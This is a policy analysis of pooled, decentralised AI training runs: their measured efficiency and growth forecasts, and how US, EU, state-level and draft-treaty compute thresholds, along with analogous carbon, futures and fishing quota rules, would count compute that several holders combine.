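loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Converting this to compute gives an overhead of M^0.24, and 7.8×10^25 effective FLOP for the thirty holders. Of the four candidate formulas the paper tested on held-out results, this one did worst, with an average error of about 0.4%. That is large compared with the total penalty for eight copies at that size, which is 1.1%. The paper leaves the choice of formula as an open problem.

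The pool's effective compute would plausibly be between about 3×10^25 and 1.2×10^26. The low end is based on a model thousands of times smaller than the one the pool would want to train, so 9×10^25 seems a reasonable working figure. Even at the low end, the pool would have about five times as much effective compute as any of its members, so a regulator shouldn't rely on waste to keep a pool weak.

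### The pooled runs so far

Four published runs trained a language model from scratch over the internet, using compute from many contributors. The table compares them with three models trained in ordinary data centres. FLOP figures use the 6 × N × D approximation. Scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, calculated from results in *Covenant-72B*, which gives six of the models the same tests.

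| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 machines, joining and leaving | not in the comparison |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0×10^22 | 30 providers, up to 14 machines at once | 57.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | approved contributors only | 49.0 |
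| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | at least 70, about 17 at a time | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^22 | one company | 61.3 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | one project | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | one company | 71.3 |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes INTELLECT-1 as the first model of its size that people across the world trained together. Training used up to 112 H100 chips, in machines of eight chips each, on three continents. The team used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and rounded each number to 8 bits, which together cut traffic to 1/400 of what data parallelism would need. The chips spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing. The model did somewhat worse than Llama 2 7B, which had fewer parameters but about 40% more training compute.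 Epoch AI puts it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better pooled model. The company Nous Research organised the Consilience 40B run, using a method that exchanges only the most important changes, but at every step. Covenant's developers tested a version that had used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and it scored lower on all seven tests. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, it got 24.2%, about what guessing would get. The run was still going on at the time, and the two models were trained on different text, so the result can't be attributed to the training method alone.

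Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that pooling can work at a moderately large scale. Covenant AI trained it with SparseLoCo and let anyone join who could supply a machine with at least eight B200s, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. In each round, contributors computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged their changes to the model in 70 seconds, over connections with download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110. This kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, which trained a model a seventh of the size, the chips were busy about 82% of the time when the run was at its largest.

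Covenant-72B scored about the same as K2, which had 15% more compute, and slightly below Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much. With 17 copies, the overhead formula would give Covenant only about 2.7×10^23 effective FLOP, half of K2's total, so it did better than the formula predicts. A 72-billion-parameter model may lose less from being split, and SparseLoCo may waste less than the original DiLoCo. But Covenant's training ended on higher-quality text, over a quarter of it instructions, and the better text alone could explain the result. After Covenant and K2 were each trained as chat assistants, the comparison was more mixed. Covenant scored higher on competition mathematics (26.3 against 19.1) and lower on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

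Open membership caused waste that the formula leaves out. Covenant AI had to guard against people who submitted useless or copied work to collect rewards. A checking program measured how much each submission reduced the model's error on small samples of text. Every contributor had an assigned share of the data, and if a submission helped more with other text than with its own share, the program gave it a negative score. The run also had a limit of 20 contributors per round and deliberately kept spare ones ready to replace anyone who left. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted, so nearly a third of the submissions never reached the model. If the rejected contributors did as much computing as the others, the run used about 6.9×10^23 FLOP in total.

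Covenant AI also couldn't plan on a fixed amount of compute. Fewer people took part than it expected, so it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps partway through training to extend the run until the model had seen enough text.

The effort was small by commercial standards. Seventeen contributors together processed about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out at 7×10^16 FLOP/s. About 170 H100s can sustain that speed at 40% utilisation, and each of the thirty holders has ten times as many.

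*Agora* describes a more recent run, from July 2026, that trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. Their combined speed averaged about that of 19 H100s. The run had nearly five times as many participants as Covenant-72B is known to have had, but used only about a twentieth of the compute. No run by separate owners seems to have exceeded Covenant-72B's compute since.

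### Growth and ceilings

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. They had been growing much faster, however. Their compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training had recently grown about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

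years to catch up ≈ ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

For a gap of 1,000 this gives five years. Epoch's own figure is five and a half, which would be in 2031.

The published runs of 2026 are well below that trend. Twenty times Consilience's compute would be about 6×10^24 FLOP, roughly equal to one of the thirty allowances. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth as much. One slow year doesn't show that the trend has ended, because a single well-funded project could bring the largest run back up to it.

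The starting gap may also have been wider than one of Epoch's comparisons suggests. Epoch put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken about six days. The schedule of its training rounds implies that it took about 80 days, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

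Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop the growth of pooled runs. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques for reducing traffic, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit rounding. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would cut the traffic per parameter to an eighth, so the same connections could serve a model eight times as large. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so that model would take 64 times as much compute. Exchanging changes while the chips keep computing would allow another doubling in size, or four times the compute. This saving is smaller than it looks, because a larger run uses more chips and leaves less computing time to overlap with each exchange. Together, these steps would raise compute from INTELLECT-1's 6×10^22 FLOP to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP without faster connections. Epoch acknowledges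 that developers haven't tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination, and expects some of them to fail.

Finding enough chips is harder, because a decentralised project can only use those whose owners choose to join. Epoch counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The largest data centres each hold less than 2% of them, and many of the others must sit idle for long periods. To gauge how much of this capacity a project could use, Epoch looks at how much computing power similar projects have attracted.

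| Comparison | Basis | Size of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers | Peak speed of 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s for 100 days | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| Bitcoin, whose miners earn money for their computing | Equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI site | 3×10^27 FLOP |
| The thirty holders | 51,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days | 1.7×10^26 FLOP |

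Folding@home was the largest volunteer computing project ever, and at its peak it was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. A training run of that size would match those of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. Bitcoin mining chips can't train a language model, so Bitcoin's ceiling measures how much money a decentralised network can attract. That ceiling was still enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025.

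Both estimates leave out the overhead of splitting the run. If we apply Epoch's factor of six for 10,000 copies, Folding@home's 2×10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to about 3.5×10^24 FLOP at a single site, which is less than one of the thirty allowances. Bitcoin's compute would be equivalent to about 5×10^26 FLOP. Volunteers could reduce the number of copies by splitting each one among many machines, as Pluralis does, but then they would have to keep those machines working together.

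Epoch takes the two comparisons as limits and concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, which would take three to six years at the current growth rate. It considers a frontier-scale run over the internet technically feasible but unlikely this decade. The companies that could supply enough chips have no reason to join, because they can afford their own data centres, which train models more efficiently. That leaves smaller companies and volunteers, who would have to catch up while frontier runs keep growing.

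### Why holders of allowances are different

Epoch's forecast is about people who have to be recruited one by one, so much of it doesn't apply to a world with compute allowances. The thirty holders already have 51,000 data-centre chips, which together are about eight times as fast as Folding@home at its peak. Pooling them would take thirty agreements, while a volunteer project needs many thousands of people to keep their computers switched on.

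A rich company today can build a larger data centre whenever it wants a larger model, so it has little reason to accept the losses from slow connections. Under a binding allowance, it would have to choose between a model trained with 5.8×10^24 FLOP and a share in one worth perhaps fifteen times as much. An effective limit on individual holders would therefore create demand for pooling among the organisations that Epoch expects to stay out.

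Contracts also remove some of the waste. Known institutions can promise to supply a certain number of chips on certain dates, so the operator can plan the learning rate in advance and doesn't need a reserve of spare contributors. Because each holder can run a full copy of the model, thirty copies are enough, which keeps the overhead near a factor of two instead of six.

Volunteers have one advantage in that they mostly give away computing time they weren't using, whereas a holder that joins a pool gives up the chance to train anything else for those 100 days. Competing holders may also dislike their rivals getting the same model. These agreements seem most likely among holders with a shared purpose, such as universities or the research institutes of allied governments.

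Reaching the frontier would still take far more than thirty holders. A run with a thousand times the compute of the largest decentralised runs in Epoch's survey would use about 6×10^26 FLOP. By the overhead formula, matching a single-site run of that size would take about 320 holders with 1,700 H100s each, and matching one of 3×10^27 FLOP would take about 2,300. Halving every allowance would multiply the number of holders needed by about 2.4 rather than 2, because training with more copies of the model wastes more compute.

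## How laws and draft treaties count a run and a cluster

Lawmakers can count the machines at a site or the operations used to train a model. In the thirty holders' pool, each site is a medium-sized data centre that few rules would cover, but the model the holders train together takes 1.7×10^26 FLOP, seventeen times the EU's threshold. Small differences in wording determine which of these figures a regulator sees and whether anyone has to report it.

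### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It still matters because later drafters borrowed its figures. The order required companies to report on any model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

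A cluster was large only if it met three conditions at once:

- The machines were physically co-located in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning either directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

Reaching that speed with 16-bit numbers takes about 101,000 H100s. Each of the thirty holders has 1.7% of that number, and all thirty together have about half. A pool that trains over the internet would also fail the first two conditions, because its sites are far apart and their connections are slow.

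If the holders shipped their 51,000 H100 chips to one hall, whether the order covered the cluster would depend on the number format used to measure its speed, which the order didn't specify. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Together, the chips could perform 5.0×10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is below the order's threshold, or 1.01×10^20 with 8-bit numbers, which is just enough to meet it.

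The words "single datacenter" mattered more for large holders with fast connections. The three holders with 17,000 H100s each could link their sites by dedicated fibre and train about as well as one big data centre. A link like Continuum's has more than a thousand times the bandwidth the order required, but the sites would still have counted as three clusters. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same bandwidth and speed figures but did not require a single data centre, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick. Under that wording the three sites could have counted as one cluster, but the thirty small holders, with 1 gigabit per second each, would still have counted as thirty.

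Harned also writes that the order's 10^26 threshold applied only to training on a cluster of this kind, which would mean that no pool spread over several sites ever had to report its model. The order's text supports this only for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Under section 4.2(c), a cloud company had to report such a customer only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a large co-located cluster. Section 4.2(b), which defined what companies had to report, listed the run threshold and the cluster test as separate items, and the run threshold made no mention of clusters.

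So thirty American companies that pooled their compute would have had to report the model. But if thirty foreign institutes had trained the same model by each renting 1,700 chips in a different US data centre, their cloud companies would not have had to report anything. This is odd, since the government was presumably more worried about the foreign institutes.

The drafters may not have intended another difference in wording. Only "companies" had to report models, while individuals and "other organizations or entities" also had to report clusters. Under a literal reading, thirty universities would have had to report a large cluster but could have trained a model of any size without reporting it. The order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the technical definitions of models and clusters, but not change who had to report.

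### Dean Ball's objection to limits per facility

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball objects to know-your-customer rules, which would make data centres verify the identity of people who train large models on their machines. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so drafters usually apply the duty only above some amount of compute. SB 1047 would have applied it to customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and the Commerce Department proposed its own rule in 2024.

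Ball argues that people can see from a threshold like this how to avoid the check, by splitting the training run into pieces small enough to stay below the threshold at each facility. This might take three or four pieces, or a great many.

Each of the thirty holders would fall below such a threshold without trying to avoid it. At the usual 40% utilisation, a customer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, so no data centre operator would have a reason to ask what the chips were for.

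Ball's objection is stronger now than when he made it, soon after the veto of SB 1047. Nobody knew then whether a developer could split training between data centres with different owners or across a mixture of chips. Researchers have since done both at a moderate scale, the first with Covenant-72B and the second with Decoupled DiLoCo.

It works only against limits per facility, not against run thresholds. Ball distrusts thresholds of any kind for other reasons. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers, but raising it would miss small models that have become as capable as older large ones. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, some models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. These problems are serious, but they would be just as serious if nobody pooled compute.

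### The EU's cumulative count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if the cumulative amount of computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Article doesn't mention sites, owners or dates. All 1.7×10^26 FLOP of the thirty holders' parallel run would count, as would every stint of a relay, because "cumulative" covers compute from different times and places.

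Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model's total includes the compute for every activity meant to improve it before release, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of text), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If most members of a pool supply material to one trainer at INTELLECT-2's ratio, including their compute raises the trainer's total from 5.8×10^24 FLOP to 3.2×10^25, well above the threshold.

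The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines help with two questions the Article leaves open. One is who has to comply when several organisations develop a model together. Under the guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium usually counts as the model's provider, though sometimes the consortium itself does. In the thirty holders' case, the provider would probably be the operator they appoint.

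The other question is when someone who trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough test is whether the further training takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original:

modification ÷ original > 1/3

Suppose the thirty holders train a model in turn, each publishing its version before the next continues. The second holder adds 100% to the compute already spent, and the third adds 50%. The fourth adds exactly a third, which isn't enough because the addition must exceed a third, and every later holder adds less. Twenty-seven of the thirty would therefore count only as modifiers, even though the last of them releases a model trained with a total of 1.7×10^26 FLOP.

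A regulator could reasonably refuse to apply the test this way if the holders had agreed on the whole relay in advance, since the stints would then be parts of one project. Refusing would be harder to justify if each holder had picked up the latest public model without any agreement.

If a modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the guidelines instead compare the modifier's own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Each of the thirty holders would exceed that, so a late member of the relay would count as a provider if it didn't know how much compute its predecessors had used. Otherwise it would count as a modifier.

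Harned points out that the EU's rules may leave a gap. A company could train a large model that it never offers in Europe, then use that model to train a smaller one with less than 10^25 FLOP and sell only the smaller one there. The recital closes part of this gap, because the compute used to generate text with the large model counts towards the small one. It is much less clear that the compute used to train the large model counts too. As Harned notes, however, the threshold isn't the only way to classify a model. The Act also allows benchmarks and other technical evidence, and the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

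### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also counts compute by model. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The definition has no cluster requirement, so the thirty holders' joint model is a frontier model.

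It is less clear that any of the thirty organisations is a *frontier developer*, the category to which the duties in California's law apply. The law defines this as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Each organisation has used about a seventeenth of that amount. On a strict reading, the law would therefore cover the model but place no duties on the organisations that made it.

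A court could get around this by deciding that the operator used the whole pool's compute or, if the holders had formed a company, that the company did. But the drafters could have avoided the problem by asking only whether a person took part in training a frontier model.

SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework. They apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue of more than $500 million. Companies are affiliates if they are under common control, and partners in a contract usually aren't. Thirty firms with annual revenues of $100 million each could therefore train the model jointly without any of them counting as a large developer.

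New York's RAISE Act has the same problem with spending. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, training a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and the act applied to anyone who had personally spent over $100 million on training such models. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million to $100 million. At that price, the pool's run would cost $120 million to $170 million, so the model would qualify as a frontier model, but the act would not apply to the holders because each would have spent only $4 million to $6 million.

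The final version of the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses a revenue threshold of $500 million instead. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large frontier developers. Pools of small firms may therefore remain outside the main duties in all three states.

A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would count compute in the same way for a different purpose. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so a pool would want to know in advance which members would have to pay.

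### A ban based on capabilities

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, a superintelligent system either matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no threshold for compute, chips or sites.

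Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the bill's second layer, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

On this description, the ban has no special rule for linked sites because none is needed. If the thirty holders trained a model with one of the traits, the ban would apply just as it would to a model trained in a single building. Finding someone responsible would also be much easier than under SB 53, because all thirty would have helped to develop or fund the system, and the amount each contributed wouldn't matter. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to recklessness, so a holder who lent its chips to the pool without asking what they would be used to train might also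 be at risk.

The drawback of this approach is its breadth. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes some of the listed traits to models already in use. A ban on traits is also hard to apply to a pool that hasn't finished training, because the finished model isn't there to test. The bill would separately pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written its rules. If the agency defined "advanced" by compute, it too would have to decide how to add up contributions.

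### A draft treaty that limits both runs and clusters

The most thorough treatment of pooling is in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI. The researchers say they would prefer to restrict capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore limit compute, with separate rules for runs and clusters.

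| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports it in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training above 10^23 FLOP, including of models older than the treaty | Banned |

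One of the thirty holders working alone would reach the 10^24 limit in about 17 days, while the pool would reach it in 14 hours. Pooling therefore makes little difference to holders of this size, who would already be under close supervision.

The supervision comes from the rules on clusters. Governments would have to register every *covered chip cluster* and keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A set of chips is covered if it amounts to more than 16 H100-equivalents, and each of the thirty holders has over a hundred times that many. Chips in different places count as one "networked cluster" if they meet any one of three tests:

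1. They are physically co-located.
2. The total bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 gigabits per second.
3. They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Suppose two university laboratories have ten H100s each. If both keep them in the same building, they have a cluster of twenty and must register it, even if they never work together. The same is true if the laboratories are in different towns but are connected by a 40-gigabit line. If they have only an ordinary internet connection, they don't need to register until they use their chips for a joint task, when the third test applies.

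The executive order covered only pools that met all of its conditions, so a pool could escape by failing one. Scher and colleagues' definition covers a pool that meets any one of three conditions. The third covers DiLoCo and every similar method, no matter how slow the connections are or how rarely the sites exchange updates.

The second test needs more careful wording. The draft defines bandwidth as a sum over separate machines, so thirty sites with 1 gigabit per second each would exceed the limit of 25, although none of their connections is fast. By that reading, almost any large group of computers on the internet would be a networked cluster. The commentary suggests that this wasn't the intention, because it explains 25 gigabits per second as more than internet connections outside data centres can normally carry, which makes sense only if the limit applies to each connection separately.

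The draft is clearer than the executive order about numerical precision. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or an equal score on a measure that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the speed but halves the length, so switching to it doesn't change the score.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 by calculating what one such cluster could do alone. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The reasoning behind the withdrawn US exemption for 1,700 chips was similar and has the same weakness, since both assume that holders don't pool their chips.

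The draft explicitly prohibits both pooling and compute structuring. Under Article V, owners of unregistered chips may not combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments also may not break up a covered cluster to avoid registering it.

### The 2026 amendment on memory

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents originally applied only to speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit, on memory. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, now also has to be registered, whatever its speed. MIRI made the change because it found through modelling that unregistered clusters could together exceed the run limits, at extra cost. It estimates that the amendment nearly doubles that cost.

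Limiting memory makes sense for this purpose. Every DiLoCo worker stores the whole model, so the memory at each site limits the size of the model a pool can train. A limit on speed only slows training, and a pool can make up for that by adding members.

The draft also lets the head of its technical body make further changes to the run limits or the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous. A change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. This process is much faster than amending a statute, which is useful because training methods have changed quickly.

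### Relays, merged models and outside material

A parallel run is the easiest arrangement to count under all these rules, because it is plainly one process that produces one model. For the other arrangements, the count depends more on how each text defines training. The table shows how much compute each rule would count towards its threshold of 10^25, 10^26 or 10^24 if the arrangement used all thirty holders' full allowances, or as many as it could.

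| Arrangement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | 1.7×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |
| Relay planned in advance | 1.7×10^26 | 1.7×10^26, if the stints count as one training run | 1.7×10^26, or 5.8×10^24 per stint if each is a separate run |
| Parts added to Llama 3.1 405B and merged | 2.1×10^26, if the parts count | 2.1×10^26, if the parts count | Each part is a separate run; the draft doesn't say how to treat the merged model |
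| Material for one trainer, at INTELLECT-2's ratio | 3.2×10^25 | 5.8×10^24, unless generating text counts | 5.8×10^24 |

The draft treaty is weaker on relays than the EU's law. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and they treat training after the initial phase as a separate run with its own limit. They don't say whether to add up the compute from successive runs. Adding the word "cumulative" would settle this. The omission is less serious because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and an inspector who knew the model's history could refuse it.

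The same definition leaves out suppliers of training material, since generating text doesn't change a model's parameters. The suppliers' chips would still be monitored if they were in registered clusters, but their operations wouldn't count towards the limit on the run. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

Merged models are hard to assess under every rule that counts compute. If the holders each train an addition to Llama 3.1 405B, each adds about 15% to the compute Meta used to train it, well below the Commission's one-third test. The person who merges the parts may use hardly any compute. That person becomes the provider of a new model only if training the parts counts as part of the modification. The modification would then have used 4.6 times as much compute as the original model. The Act's wording supports counting the parts, because their parameters end up in the finished model and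 somebody had to train them. SB 53 is harder to read this way, because it refers to changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, and the person doing the merging didn't train the parts.

Holders could also keep their models separate and have them work together. Harned describes a method called mixture of agents, in which language models receive one another's answers before giving their own. Researchers combined six freely available models this way and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. If thirty holders did the same, each model would have its own total of 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and a run threshold would have no joint model to apply to. A rule on capabilities could still cover the combination if it treated all thirty models as one system. This is a much weaker kind of pooling because none of the models is trained with the others' compute.

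### Why a good definition may still be hard to enforce

The third test in MIRI's draft prohibited pooled training from the start, but MIRI acknowledges that "forbidden things aren’t necessarily enforceable". An inspector who finds a small cluster can count the chips, add up their memory and look at the network connection. The inspector can't see whether the chips are working with others at other sites, and the owner can deny it. Although the draft already prohibited everything the memory limit was meant to stop, the limit is useful because an inspector can check it in one visit to the site.

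Rules that count compute by model have a similar difficulty, because they depend on an operator to report the thirty holders' combined total. In a peer-to-peer network without an operator, it would be hard to identify the EU's "provider" or California's "frontier developer".

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit for each site, so that a pool would need an impractical number of members. But smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate, and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it could become quite difficult below 100, which is where their own limit of 16 falls. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even less feasible to enforce, but they acknowledge that the coalition might eventually have to reduce it to 8.

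## How other quota and threshold systems treat combined holdings

Regulators of carbon allowances, futures, fishing quotas and cash transactions have had to decide for decades when to count several people's holdings as one. The answer depends mostly on what the limit is for. If the harm comes from one person controlling too much, the rules add combined holdings together, because people who combine them can cause the same harm. If only the total matters, the rules can let people pool their holdings, because it makes no difference how they divide the total among themselves.

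### California's carbon market

California caps greenhouse gas emissions by issuing a limited number of allowances, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, which companies can trade. A *holding limit* restricts how many allowances a company can have at any time, so that nobody can buy up enough to manipulate the price. The limit is

0.1 × base + 0.025 × (annual allowance budget − base)

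where the base is 25 million allowances. With an annual budget of 300 million, the limit is about 9.4 million, or 3% of the year's supply.

The California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* set out which companies have to share a holding limit. Two companies have a *direct corporate association* if one has more than 50% of the other by any of several measures, such as shares, votes or common directors, or if they have the same parent. The group gets one holding limit, and members that keep separate accounts have to divide it among themselves.

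Stakes above 20% and up to 50% create only an indirect association, which the companies must disclose but which doesn't make them share a limit. In a chain of part-owned companies, the rule multiplies the stakes. If one company owns 50% of a second, which owns 45% of a third, the first has 22.5% of the third and they have an indirect association. If the second owned only 35% of the third, the first would have 17.5% and they would have no association.

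A joint venture with two equal owners therefore normally gets a limit of its own. Two unrelated companies that have each reached their limit could set one up and increase their combined holdings by half. California forbids companies to hold allowances on someone else's behalf, but the regulator would have to show that the venture was doing so.

The amendments also cover links that don't involve ownership. They treat companies as directly associated if they share an adviser who knows their positions, because the adviser could help them act together. The companies can apply for an exemption if the adviser has no authority over their decisions and no access to the trading system. Each company must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the adviser won't pass on its position to others. The exemption takes effect only if every company that shares the adviser gets it. Newly linked companies have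 until the end of 2027 to say how they will divide their limit, which suggests the Board expects the rule to apply to companies that have never thought of themselves as a group.

Companies that need allowances to cover their own emissions get a more generous exemption than companies that only trade them. Up to a set amount, allowances don't count towards the limit once the company has moved them into a compliance account, from which it can't sell them.

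### US futures markets

A futures contract fixes the price of a commodity for delivery at a later date. Someone with enough of these contracts can demand more of the commodity than the sellers can find, and so dictate the price. *Position limits* prevent this by capping how many contracts one person may hold. Under the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), an exchange's own limit for the period around delivery normally can't exceed 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. Exchanges must also follow the federal rules on whose positions to add together.

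Those rules are in regulation 150.4. The regulator, the CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission), requires people to add the following to their own positions:

- positions in any account whose trading they control
- positions in any account in which they have an ownership interest of 10% or more
- positions of anyone with whom they act under an express or implied agreement

The rule on agreements is much older than the current regulation, which dates from 2016. The 2003 Code of Federal Regulations already treated people acting under an agreement as "a single individual". The best-known case involved the Hunt family of Texas, who bought soybean futures in 1977. The limit was 3 million bushels, but family members together held more than 20 million. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that they had acted together, although there was no written agreement.

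Under the ownership rule, a trader who owns 10% of a company has to count all of its positions, while one who owns 9% counts none. An investor could exploit this by buying small stakes in many funds that trade alike. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*, the new regulation therefore also adds up positions in accounts with "substantially identical" trading. These count in proportion to the investor's stake, so someone with 9% of each of twelve identical funds, all at the limit, would have 108% of the limit.

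The main exemption is for owners who trade independently of the companies they own. The two must not know about each other's trading decisions or share employees who control trading. A CFTC staff letter explains that a senior officer has to certify that the owner meets the conditions. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), the ownership exemptions were meant to make common control of trading the main reason for adding positions together.

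Even so, the conditions can catch ordinary business arrangements. Mondaq's *Navigating The Regulatory Trap Of Futures Position Limits* describes two affiliated companies that shared an employee and needed permission to count their positions separately. The CFTC's staff granted it on condition that the companies restrict the flow of information between them. The lawyers who obtained the permission call the rules "a confusing regulatory trap" for many agricultural businesses.

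The CFTC's staff have also suspended parts of the regulation, which took effect in February 2017. Later that year they issued a letter promising not to enforce several requirements and to apply the rule on identical trading only to people wilfully evading the limits. FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), trade associations whose members benefit from the letter, argued that it makes the exemptions practical to use while still letting the CFTC monitor the market. The staff had already renewed the letter twice. In 2025 they extended it until a new regulation takes effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025). The strictest parts of the 2016 regulation therefore applied as written for only a few months, so it is hard to know how well they would have worked.

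### Fishing quotas off the US West Coast

The Pacific groundfish programme divides each year's permitted catch among the owners of *quota shares*, which are percentages of the total. eCFR's *Shorebased IFQ Program* limits how much of each species one person may own or control, for example 2.6% for Dover sole, 3% for northern sablefish and 10% for Pacific whiting. These limits stop a few companies from taking over the fishery, since the limit on the total catch already protects the fish.

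Stakes in companies count in proportion. Suppose someone owns 1.5% of the northern sablefish quota and half of a company that owns another 2%. That person's total is

1.5% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%

which is within the 3% limit. But if the same person also runs the company, the company's whole 2% should count as quota under their control. The total is then 3.5%, which is over the limit.

The definition of control covers contracts as well as shares. A person controls quota if they can direct the owner's business, replace its managers, block a sale of the quota, or restrict how the owner uses it or sells the fish. The definition also includes control "through any means whatsoever". A fish processor could therefore control quota it doesn't own by lending money to a boat owner on condition that the whole catch goes to its plant.

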